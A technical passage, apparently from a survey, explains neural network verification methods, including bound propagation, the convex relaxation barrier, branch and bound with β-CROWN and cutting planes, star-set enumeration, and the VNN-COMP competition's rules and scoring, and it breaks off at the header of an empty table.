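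Much of that speed comes from graphics processors, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. The backward pass is mostly matrix multiplication, so it can process all the neurons in a layer, or many input regions, together. Simplex is harder to run this way because each pivot depends on the one before. Machine learning libraries can also calculate the gradients for the slopes automatically, as they do for weights during training.

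Early implementations covered only particular architectures, and researchers had to derive the formulas again for each new one. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that removed most of this work. It treats a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and has a rule for replacing each operation with linear bounds.

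auto_LiRPA visits the operations in reverse order. In a residual network, one layer's output may feed two later operations, so the library adds the coefficients from both before moving to earlier operations, just as backpropagation adds gradients.

auto_LiRPA can also carry linear bounds forwards from the input. Xu and colleagues compare the options on a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

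| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −56 | 32 |
| Linear bounds carried forwards | −56 | 24.3 |
| Linear bounds carried backwards | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

Working backwards helps because the verifier combines all of a neuron's effects on the output before choosing a linear bound for that neuron. Working forwards, it has to relax the neuron before computing those effects.

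The difference can be much larger on trained networks. One test used a small Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which had ordinary training and classified sentences as positive or negative with 82% accuracy. The property was that replacing any one word with a synonym would not change a correct answer. Interval arithmetic proved this for 0.6% of the test sentences. Carrying linear bounds forwards through the hidden layers and then backwards from the output proved it for 65%. With up to six words replaced, this combined method proved 38.7%. It proved nothing on an LSTM, an older design for text, which also had ordinary training.

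According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN still uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds in 2026. The library now also supports pooling layers and trigonometric functions, among others.

### Time and memory

A single backward pass from the output is quick, but its lines require l and u for every unstable neuron in every hidden layer. To find them, CROWN runs a backward pass from each of these neurons as if it were an output, starting with the earliest layers. These passes account for most of the computation.

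Running a network once takes about mn² multiplications if it has m layers of n neurons, while CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is roughly 10⁷ multiplications to run the network and 10¹¹ for CROWN. The ratio is about 10,000, the total number of neurons. α-CROWN repeats CROWN's calculation at every gradient step.

Memory use grows with the square of the layer width. To bound one layer of 10,000 neurons in terms of another layer of the same size, a verifier needs a table of 100 million coefficients, which takes 400 megabytes in 32-bit arithmetic. It needs two such tables, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper bounds, for each region it processes at the same time.

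Verifiers can reduce computation by combining backward passes with interval arithmetic. A verifier can run interval arithmetic first, as MIPVerify does, and then make backward passes only for the neurons that remain unstable. It can also use intervals for all the hidden layers and make a backward pass only from the outputs. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network once per output, but the bounds are looser.

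Xu and colleagues measured this combination during training, which requires recalculating the bounds for every batch of images. The figures below are for a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 using four graphics cards. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Interval bounds | 22.2 | 7.1 |
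| Intervals, then a backward pass from all ten outputs | 56.1 | 20.5 |
| Intervals, then a backward pass from a single combined output | 33.4 | 10.3 |

The last row is for bounding the training loss, a single number that measures the network's error, instead of the ten class scores. With a separate pass for each output, two of the four network designs ran out of memory on CIFAR-10, and all four did on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

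### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes and faster hardware can only bring the bounds closer to the best that the relaxation allows. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how good that best bound is for all methods that relax each activation function separately, using only l and u for its input. These methods include Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, and the later α-CROWN also fits the description.

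The triangle is the tightest relaxation of this kind for a ReLU, so no method in the family can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses a triangle for every neuron and computes each l and u by solving such linear programs too. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a triangle linear program only if that program uses looser values of l and u.

Some researchers had tried duality, which attaches a multiplier to each equation in the network. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound on the output. One version keeps the exact ReLUs in the equations instead of replacing them with triangles, but Salman and colleagues proved that its best bound equals the best bound from relaxing each activation separately. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid and several other common functions. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. In the two-neuron example it is 0.75, so none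 of these methods can prove f ≤ 0.6 without splitting.

To find out how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best relaxation exactly, solving linear programs for the hidden neurons as well as the outputs. The experiments used more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for handwritten digits on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The columns for the two relaxations give the share of test images that each failed to prove robust, including images the network misclassifies. MIPVerify had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the true share is known only to within a range.

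| Training and radius | Broken by an attack | True share not robust, from MIPVerify | Not proved by the best relaxation | Not proved by a fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
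| Certified, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

The best relaxation always did better than the fast one, but on the networks without certified training its results were still far from the true values. In the third row, at least 27% of the images are robust but the best relaxation could not prove it. Certified training, which tightens a relaxation of this kind, nearly eliminates the gap.

Salman and colleagues also estimated the smallest change that alters the classification, using ten images from each dataset. On digit networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest change an attack could find was 1.5 to 5 times the radius the relaxations could prove. Part of this gap may exist because the attack missed smaller changes. The MIPVerify results above are better evidence, because they show that many of the unproved images are robust.

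The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each activation as a function of its input z alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the values that feed into the neuron, as Anderson and colleagues had done for mixed-integer programs. Its fast propagation method proved more than the best triangle relaxation could. Neither this method nor Anderson and colleagues' formulation would help with the two-neuron example.

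### Relaxing several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link the outputs of several ReLUs. In the example, as x goes from −1 to 1, the pair (h₁, h₂) stays at (0, 0) until x = 0, moves in a straight line to (½, 0) and then in another to (1, ½). All these points satisfy

h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ ½.

Neither triangle implies this inequality, because it involves both neurons. Adding it lowers the bound from 0.75 to the exact maximum of 0.5, which proves the property without splits.

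This case is unusually favourable, since the new inequality is a bound on the output itself. In a large network, finding the tightest constraints on all the neurons together is as hard as verifying the network. The k-ReLU method therefore takes small groups of k neurons and finds, for each group, linear constraints that hold under every combination of on and off, of which there are up to 2ᵏ. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so a tool can use only some of them. PRIMA, a later method, computes the constraints approximately, which lets it handle more groups in the same time. The extra constraints are still much slower to compute than ordinary linear bounds.

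Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons. They choose them with verifiers' existing rules for deciding where to split, because these rules are designed to find the neurons whose separate relaxations loosen the bounds most. The verifier first computes ordinary bounds for the whole network, then adds joint constraints on the chosen neurons and uses them to tighten the bounds. It can repeat these steps any number of times without loosening the bounds.

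Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou and tested it on robustness problems for fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits. It solved 49% more problems than the basic version of Marabou and reduced the running time by 17%. They compared it only with other bound-tightening methods in Marabou, so these results don't show how it would compare with verifiers that run on GPUs.

### Sound but incomplete

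In exact arithmetic, bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, since a bound of 0.75 leaves open whether f ≤ 0.6. (α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding could in principle affect a very close result.)

Splitting the neurons into on and off cases doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose a verifier splits both neurons in the example. The network is then linear in every case, but bound propagation still lets x range over the whole interval from −1 to 1:

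| Case | Output | Bound from propagation | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only neuron 1 on | x | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 1 − x | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only neuron 2 on | 1 − 2x | 3 | no such input |

Three of the four bounds are above 0.6, and one of those belongs to a case that cannot occur. The verifier uses each split to replace a ReLU with a straight line, but does not enforce the split's condition on x. *Fast and Complete* proves that, for this reason, branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete even after splitting every neuron. To be complete, the verifier must either include the split conditions when it computes bounds or check the remaining cases with a linear program.

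## Branch and bound on graphics processors

Bound propagation alone cannot prove the property of the two-neuron example, because its best bound is 0.75 and the property needs 0.6. Branch and bound splits such a problem into smaller ones, which usually have tighter bounds, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, wrote this down as a general scheme for networks. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem, and repeats these steps:

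1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute an upper bound on its output.
2. If the bound is low enough to satisfy the property, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from the subproblem. If one of them breaks the property, return it as a counterexample and stop.
4. If none does, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

When the list is empty, the property is proved.

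Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet both fit this scheme, although their developers had described them as satisfiability solvers. They each split on neurons. Reluplex looks for a counterexample in step 3 by making repairs, and its bounds come from a relaxation that only requires h to be at least 0, at least z and at most u. In the two-neuron example, this relaxation allows an output of 1. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, which allows 0.75, but it has no rule for deciding which neuron to split first.

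This view of the tools made it easy to change one part at a time. Planet builds its relaxation once, at the start. Bunel and colleagues rebuilt it with new values of l and u after every split. This took over a second per subproblem, compared with about a millisecond for Planet, but required far fewer subproblems. They also tried splitting the input region instead of the neurons, and used quick, loose bounds to choose which input to split. On 188 aircraft properties, the resulting verifier solved 98.4% within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% within two hours. Most of the gain came from the rebuilt bounds and the choice of split. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself.

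### Splitting neurons and splitting inputs

Splitting a neuron adds the condition z ≥ 0 to one part and z ≤ 0 to the other, and removes that neuron's relaxation error in both. If n neurons are unstable, no branch can contain more than n splits. Once all n are split, the network is linear within that branch, and a linear program can find its exact maximum under the added conditions. The search therefore always ends with a correct verdict after at most 2ⁿ final cases, which makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks.

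Splitting an input cuts its range in two, for example [−1, 1] into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. Every part is still a box, so a verifier can recompute all the bounds by ordinary bound propagation. In the two-neuron example, this cut is the same as splitting neuron 1, because z₁ = x. With two or more inputs, a neuron's boundary is usually slanted, so splitting the neuron produces parts that are not boxes. Input splitting has no natural last step, because a neuron may switch inside a box of any size. The bounds still improve as the boxes shrink, so the search will eventually prove any property that holds with some margin, but it may never finish if the true maximum equals the limit.

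Whether splitting inputs or neurons works better depends largely on the number of inputs. The aircraft networks have five, so a few cuts to each one make the boxes much smaller. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and halving the range of one colour value in one pixel hardly changes the bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a good rule for splitting neurons could handle convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed. Some tools use both kinds of split, such as the verifier PyRAT, which splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

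Other regions may call for other splits. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that can change at most a few pixels of an image, but by any amount. A picture of a handwritten digit has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. The tool splits on where the changed pixels are, for example by requiring at least two of them to lie in a certain part of the image. Proving the network robust under that condition covers a huge number of sets at once. With five changed pixels, the tool proved 87.2% of the test problems on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier tool. On convolutional networks, the figures were 85.9% and 61.4%.

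### One split that works and one that does not

Splitting neuron 1 of the example network gives a bound of 0 when the neuron is off and 0.5 when it is on, the same bounds as with Planet's triangles, so one split proves the property. Bound propagation gets the bound of 0.5 by setting the slope of neuron 2's lower line to ½.

Neuron 2 is a worse choice. If it is off, then h₂ = 0 and the upper line for neuron 1 gives f ≤ (x + 1)/2. Over the whole interval from −1 to 1, this can be as high as 1. If it is on, then h₂ = x − ½ and

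f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2(x − ½) = 1.5 − 1.5x,

which is 3 at x = −1. These bounds are worse than the 0.75 the verifier started with, because they include inputs that belong to the other case. Neuron 2 can only be off when x is at most ½, and only on when x is at least ½.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include these conditions without a linear program. When neuron 2 is off, ½ − x is never negative. Adding β(½ − x) to the upper bound, for any β ≥ 0, can therefore only raise it for inputs in this case, so it stays valid:

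f ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(½ − x) = ½ + ½β + (½ − β)x

At β = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75. When neuron 2 is on, x − ½ is never negative, and the same step gives

f ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x + β(x − ½) = 1.5 − ½β + (β − 1.5)x.

Here β = 1.5 cancels the x terms, and the bound is again 0.75. In deeper networks, the verifier adds a term like this to a split neuron's coefficient during CROWN's backward pass from the output. It then adjusts β and α-CROWN's slopes together by gradient steps. Any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time. Wang and colleagues proved that, if all l and u values are fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the triangles and the split conditions.

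In the example, 0.75 is still too high. The split on neuron 2 also tells us something about neuron 1, and the verifier has not used it yet. If x is at most ½, then z₁ lies in [−1, ½] instead of [−1, 1], and its upper line drops to (x + 1)/3, which is only 0.5 at x = ½. If x is at least ½, then neuron 1 is always on and the output is 1 − x, again at most 0.5. Recomputing neuron 1's bounds therefore completes the proof. A verifier that doesn't recompute them has to split neuron 1 as well, which gives four final cases instead of two:

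| Case | Output | Bound without β | Bound with the best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only neuron 1 on | x | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 1 − x | 2 | 0.5 |
| Only neuron 2 on | 1 − 2x | 3 | falls without limit |

No input belongs to the last case, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least ½. With a multiplier β₁ for the first condition and β₁ + 2 for the second, the bound becomes −½β₁, so raising β₁ lowers it without limit. β-CROWN detects impossible cases this way, which makes bound propagation with neuron splitting complete without linear programs.

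### What β-CROWN gained

β-CROWN bounds many subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues tested their verifier on three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 robustness properties each and a limit of one hour. Base was the hardest:

| Method for computing bounds | Mean time (seconds) | Mean number of branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
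| Bound propagation without split conditions (*Fast and Complete*) | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

The linear programs gave good bounds and needed the fewest branches, but processed fewer than one branch every two seconds, while β-CROWN averaged about 1,800 a second. The figures for the older tools come from their own developers, so some of the difference is due to hardware. On the Deep network, β-CROWN took an average of 6 seconds and 41 branches, and never timed out.

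A verifier can also stop the search early and keep the bounds it has computed. Wang and colleagues did this to compare their verifier's certified accuracy with that of incomplete methods, including PRIMA, which relaxes several neurons together. The last column shows the share of images still classified correctly under an attack, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

| Network | CROWN or DeepPoly | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Survived attack |
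|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 8 × 100 | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training | 1.0% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

For the network in the third row, a method based on semidefinite programming, a more powerful and much slower kind of relaxation, had proved 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image, compared with 21 seconds for β-CROWN. β-CROWN's results on the fully connected networks depend partly on mixed-integer programming, which Wang and colleagues used for 80% of the time limit to compute tighter l and u for some layers before they began to split.

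These results are from 2021. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and most of the improvements described below.

### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes some of the relaxation's false behaviours without removing any true ones. The constraint h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ ½ is a cut for the example network. Mixed-integer solvers generate cuts automatically, but bound propagation could not use them until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split, and adjusts it by gradient steps.

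GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver that works on the same problem. On large networks, the solver may not find any before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take the cuts from the search itself, with a method called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With the on/off variables δ from the mixed-integer encoding, this becomes

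δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1.

The cut may remove true behaviours of the network, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe. The cut holds for the entire search.

NeuralSAT learns the same kind of fact in the form of a logical clause. A two-neuron clause like this one has no effect until the search has fixed one of the neurons. A cut can tighten the bounds earlier, because it also limits the fractional values that δ₁ and δ₃ can take in the relaxation.

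Cuts that involve many neurons rule out very little. A case that took 20 splits to prove gives a cut with 20 variables, which excludes just one combination of 20 states. BICCOS therefore estimates how much each split contributed to the proof, drops the least important ones, and checks whether the remaining splits are still enough to prove the case. It also builds several shallow search trees before the main search, solely to collect cuts from them. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts in a search, and that it solved more problems than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks. The benchmarks included large image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which were too big for a mixed-integer solver to generate cuts.

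### Tightening the inner bounds

β-CROWN can recompute l and u for every hidden neuron after each split, but this takes too long because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Most implementations therefore compute these values once and keep them for the whole search. The verifier then gets stuck as it did in the example after the split on neuron 2.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reuses the linear functions of the input that bound propagation has already computed as bounds on every neuron. If a split makes the input region smaller, the verifier can evaluate these functions on the smaller region without a new backward pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with about 10 seconds for full propagation.

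The faster version of the method, relaxed clipping, looks for the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. If two inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, then neither input can be above 0, because the other is at least −1. The box shrinks to a quarter of its size, though half of the new box still violates the condition. Complete clipping is slower but more precise, because it applies the condition itself to each neuron's bounds. It can find the best multiplier for a single condition exactly by sorting a list of candidate values, and it handles several conditions by adjusting one multiplier at a time. One round of this took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to get bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten steps of the simplex method.

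In the example, clipping after the split on neuron 2 shrinks the input range to [−1, ½] in one case and [½, 1] in the other. This lowers both bounds to 0.5 and completes the proof.

Clipping can also remove inputs for which the verifier has already proved the property. In the example, the first bound with α = 0 was f ≤ ½ + ½x. Its maximum is 1, which is too high to prove f ≤ 0.6 on the whole interval, but it does prove it for every x up to 0.2. On the remaining range, from 0.2 to 1, neuron 1 is always on and the bound is 0.5, so the verifier can prove the property without splitting.

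Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% and helped prove more properties on competition benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe reductions of over 50% in problem size and running time on networks that represent Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable.

### Functions other than ReLU

A ReLU is linear on each side of 0, so 0 is the obvious place to split it, but a sigmoid or a sine has no such point. GenBaB, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), can split a neuron's range anywhere and relax the function separately on each part. It also handles operations with several inputs, such as the product of two neurons' values. It starts splitting only if ordinary bound propagation fails.

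Splitting a smooth function makes the relaxation tighter but never exact, because a short piece of a curve is still curved. The argument that n splits are always enough therefore applies only to ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces.

### Choosing the neuron

In the example, the choice between neuron 1 and neuron 2 decided whether one split was enough. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, testing every split would take longer than the search. BaBSR, the rule from Bunel, Lu and colleagues, instead uses the current bounds to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the output bound, then splits the neuron with the highest estimate.

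*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB uses quick estimates to shortlist splits, then tries each one and computes the resulting bounds. It prefers splits that improve the bounds in both cases. In the example, the trial bounds would be 0 and 0.5 for neuron 1, and 0.75 and 0.75 for neuron 2, so FSB would choose neuron 1. On the Base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's mean number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000, and its mean time from 226 to 118 seconds.

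The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues extends these trials to two levels of splits. In α,β-CROWN, they used it for the first five rounds of the search, with 15 candidates chosen by BaBSR, and then returned to FSB. This made the search 15% to 24% faster on properties that needed splitting, but solved only two more of the 1,072 problems than FSB alone (619 compared with 617). The 57% increase in solved problems that they report came from running Marabou on a single benchmark, where it solved 47 of 235 problems instead of 30.

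*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) chooses the split based on where the proof failed. The final linear bound takes its worst value at a corner of the input box. If the real network satisfies the property there, the violation is spurious, and some neuron's relaxation must be too loose at that point.

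They give an example with two neurons that affect the output equally. Neuron A has a pre-activation range of [−2, 18] and neuron B has a range of [−4, 4], so a rule based on width would split A. But if the pre-activation at the failing point is 8 for A and 0 for B, A's upper line is only 1 above the true value while B's is 2 above it, so splitting B removes more of the error.

The score for each neuron is this gap multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. It counts only neurons for which the bound uses the upper line. α-CROWN can already adjust the slope of the lower line, but only a split or a tighter range can move the upper one. Li and colleagues tested the rule in α,β-CROWN:

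| Network | BaBSR: mean branches (median) | Failing-point rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5) | 52,884 (4) | 19,768 (3) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52) | 48,757 (50) | 34,936 (32) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 911 (0) | 996 (0) | 651 (0) |

The new rule has a better mean than BaBSR on two networks and a worse one on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four, but its trials take time, and on the Deep network it averaged 10.3 seconds, compared with 7.1 for the new rule. On the Base properties that both versions solved, the new rule averaged 578 branches when it counted only errors in the upper line and 43,855 when it also counted errors in the lower line.

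Verifiers can also save time by computing fewer bounds. If proving one branch takes ten splits in a row, an ordinary verifier computes a bound after each split, but only the last bound is tight enough to complete the proof. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, try to jump straight to the depth at which the proof succeeds. Their tool, BMiner, estimates this depth from how fast the bound is improving. If the bound misses its target by 10 at the start and by 9 after one split, BMiner estimates that ten splits will be enough, applies all ten and checks the result. It then searches nearby for the exact depth before returning to the other side of each split.

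This works only if more splits rarely make the bound worse. In α,β-CROWN they sometimes do, because it re-optimises the slopes each time. Ren and colleagues found that the bound never got worse along 97% to 99% of paths on four networks, and 72% on a fifth. BMiner also has to choose many neurons from a single ranking, without accounting for how the first few splits change the scores of the rest.

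On 500 problems, BMiner reduced the average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, although it was up to 16.7% slower on some problems. It solved 385 problems, 14 more than α,β-CROWN. These tests ran on eight processor cores, so they don't show how much BMiner would help on a graphics processor, where a verifier can bound many subproblems at once.

### Enumerating every piece with star sets

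Two other complete verifiers, nnenum and NNV, work forwards from the input and can compute the exact set of outputs. They represent sets of values as star sets. A star set is defined by a centre point, some direction vectors, and linear constraints on how far one may move along each direction. According to *NNV* (2020), applying a layer's weights to a star set, or cutting it with a linear inequality, is easier than doing the same with a general polyhedron.

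At each neuron, the verifier checks whether z can take both positive and negative values within the star set. If it can, the verifier splits the set in two, leaving the positive part unchanged and setting that neuron's value to 0 throughout the negative part. In the example, the interval [−1, 1] first splits at x = 0. The left part never reaches neuron 2's switching point, so only the right part splits again, at ½. This produces three star sets, one for each straight piece of the graph, with outputs {0}, [0, 0.5] and [0, 0.5]. The verifier never generates the fourth pattern, which is impossible.

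Exact enumeration finds every piece, even when a rough bound would have been enough to prove the property for many pieces at once. Branch and bound needed only two cases to prove the same property. However, if a property is false, enumeration lets NNV compute the complete set of counterexamples.

The method works well on small networks with few inputs. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), nnenum can verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Reluplex took about ten days of computing time on the aircraft problems it solved. On larger problems, the number of star sets can grow exponentially. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the exact method as often infeasible for very large networks or many inputs. Both tools therefore try approximate sets first. In the 2025 competition,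 NNV searched for counterexamples by simulation, then tried increasingly precise approximations, and used exact star sets only as a last resort.

### Where the search breaks down

Branch and bound has trouble when the error in the bound is spread over many neurons, so that each split removes only a little of it. The two-neuron example shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Take k copies of the network, give each its own input, and add up their outputs. The true maximum is 0.5k. Suppose the property is that the sum is at most 0.6k. The first bound is 0.75k, and splitting the first neuron of one copy lowers that copy's share from 0.75 to 0.5 if the neuron is on, or to 0 if it is off. A verifier that keeps making these splits needs:

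- 13 final cases for 10 copies
- 129 for 20 copies
- about 12 billion for 100 copies

The last network has only 200 neurons, and the property holds by a wide margin. At 1,800 branches a second, branch and bound would still take months to prove it. Faster hardware would make only a few more copies feasible. But adding the cut h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ ½ to each copy proves the property without any splits. In a trained network, the groups of neurons that need such joint constraints are larger and overlap, and nobody knows in advance which groups these are.

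Experiments show the same sharp division between easy and hard problems. In Li and colleagues' tests on the Base network, the new rule needed a median of 50 branches but a mean of 48,757, so a few problems accounted for nearly all the branching. Bunel and colleagues found that every solver slowed down on a small test network as they added inputs, widened the layers or reduced the margin by which the property held, which suggests that some problems are hard for all of these methods.

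Better choices of split have mostly made the easier problems faster to solve. Davis and colleagues' 2026 tests included three networks that Wang and colleagues had also used in 2021, with 200 images each. The verifier they tested solved 70.5%, 46.5% and 41.5% of the problems, the same percentages that β-CROWN had proved robust in 2021. On the second network, attacks had failed on 65% of the images in the 2021 tests, which left 18.5% neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

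## How VNN-COMP tests verifiers and which tools have won

Most of the comparisons so far come from the developers of one of the tools compared, who chose the networks, the time limits and often the computer. VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, runs every entrant on the same problems under the same rules. According to the VNN-COMP website, it grew out of a workshop in 2019. The first edition was in 2020, and the seventh took place in Lisbon in July 2026.

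### File formats

An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. Since 2021, VNN-COMP has used ONNX files for networks, which common machine learning libraries can export, and VNN-LIB files for properties.

A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample the verifier should look for. For the two-neuron example, it would contain the conditions −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and f(x) ≥ 0.6. No input meets both, so the correct answer is "unsat" and the property holds.

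VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise grammar and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* reports that NeuralSAT received 35 penalties that year because it misread the constraints in one benchmark (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023).

Version 1.0 also could not express some useful properties, so proposers changed their networks to work around this. One benchmark compares a network's output with a linear function of its input, so its proposers added connections that copy the input to the output layer, where the property could refer to it. In a benchmark on electrical power grids, the proposers built the sines and cosines of the power equations into the network.

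VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. It allows nonlinear formulas and properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 main-track benchmarks that year came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, and that four of the six others came only in version 2.0. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

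### Machines, time limits and tracks

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent:

- 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, without a graphics card
- 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and an A10G graphics card with 24 GB
- 8 virtual processors, 61 GB of memory and a V100 graphics card with 16 GB

In 2023, two of the seven tools ran on a machine with a graphics card. In 2026, ten of the 13 did.

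The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. The rules cap the total for a benchmark at six hours, which allows, for example, six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes. The aircraft benchmark gives each of its 186 instances 116 seconds. Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap, with totals of 15 and 11.5 hours. A proof that takes 50 hours, like Reluplex's proof of property 6, could not count in the competition.

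The organisers also time each tool on trivial networks and adjust the time limits for its startup time. In 2026, startup times ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT.

Teams submit scripts that install and run their tools automatically. Teams must finalise their settings before the organisers publish the final test instances, which a program generates from a random seed. A team can therefore prepare for a particular network, but not for the images in the test.

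*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition with two tracks. Teams vote on the proposed benchmarks. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the teams form the regular track, and any others with at least one vote form the extended track. Each track has its own ranking.

### Scoring

A correct verdict earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample, and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown" scores zero. One mistake cancels 15 correct verdicts, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

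On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and every other tool's score is its points as a percentage of the leader's. A negative total counts as 0. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks in the track.

In 2026, Vibecheck gave 53 correct verdicts and no wrong ones on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples. This earned it 530 points and a score of 100. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct verdicts and one wrong one, and the penalty for the wrong verdict reduced its total to 440 points and its score to 83.0.

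This method gives every benchmark the same weight, however many instances it has. In the 2026 regular track, benchmarks ranged from 12 to 1,080 instances, so one instance could be worth more than 8 points in the final ranking or less than 0.1.

Since the organisers usually don't know the correct verdict, a tool that answers "sat" when another answers "unsat" has to provide a valid counterexample. If it does, the organisers penalise the tools that answered "unsat". A wrong "unsat" goes unpenalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

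### The editions from 2020 to 2026

The 2021 competition introduced the common file formats and machines, and the 2022 one added a standard format for counterexamples and automatic evaluation. The table shows the four editions since then, with main-track scores.

| Year | Tools ranked | Benchmarks | Winner and score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
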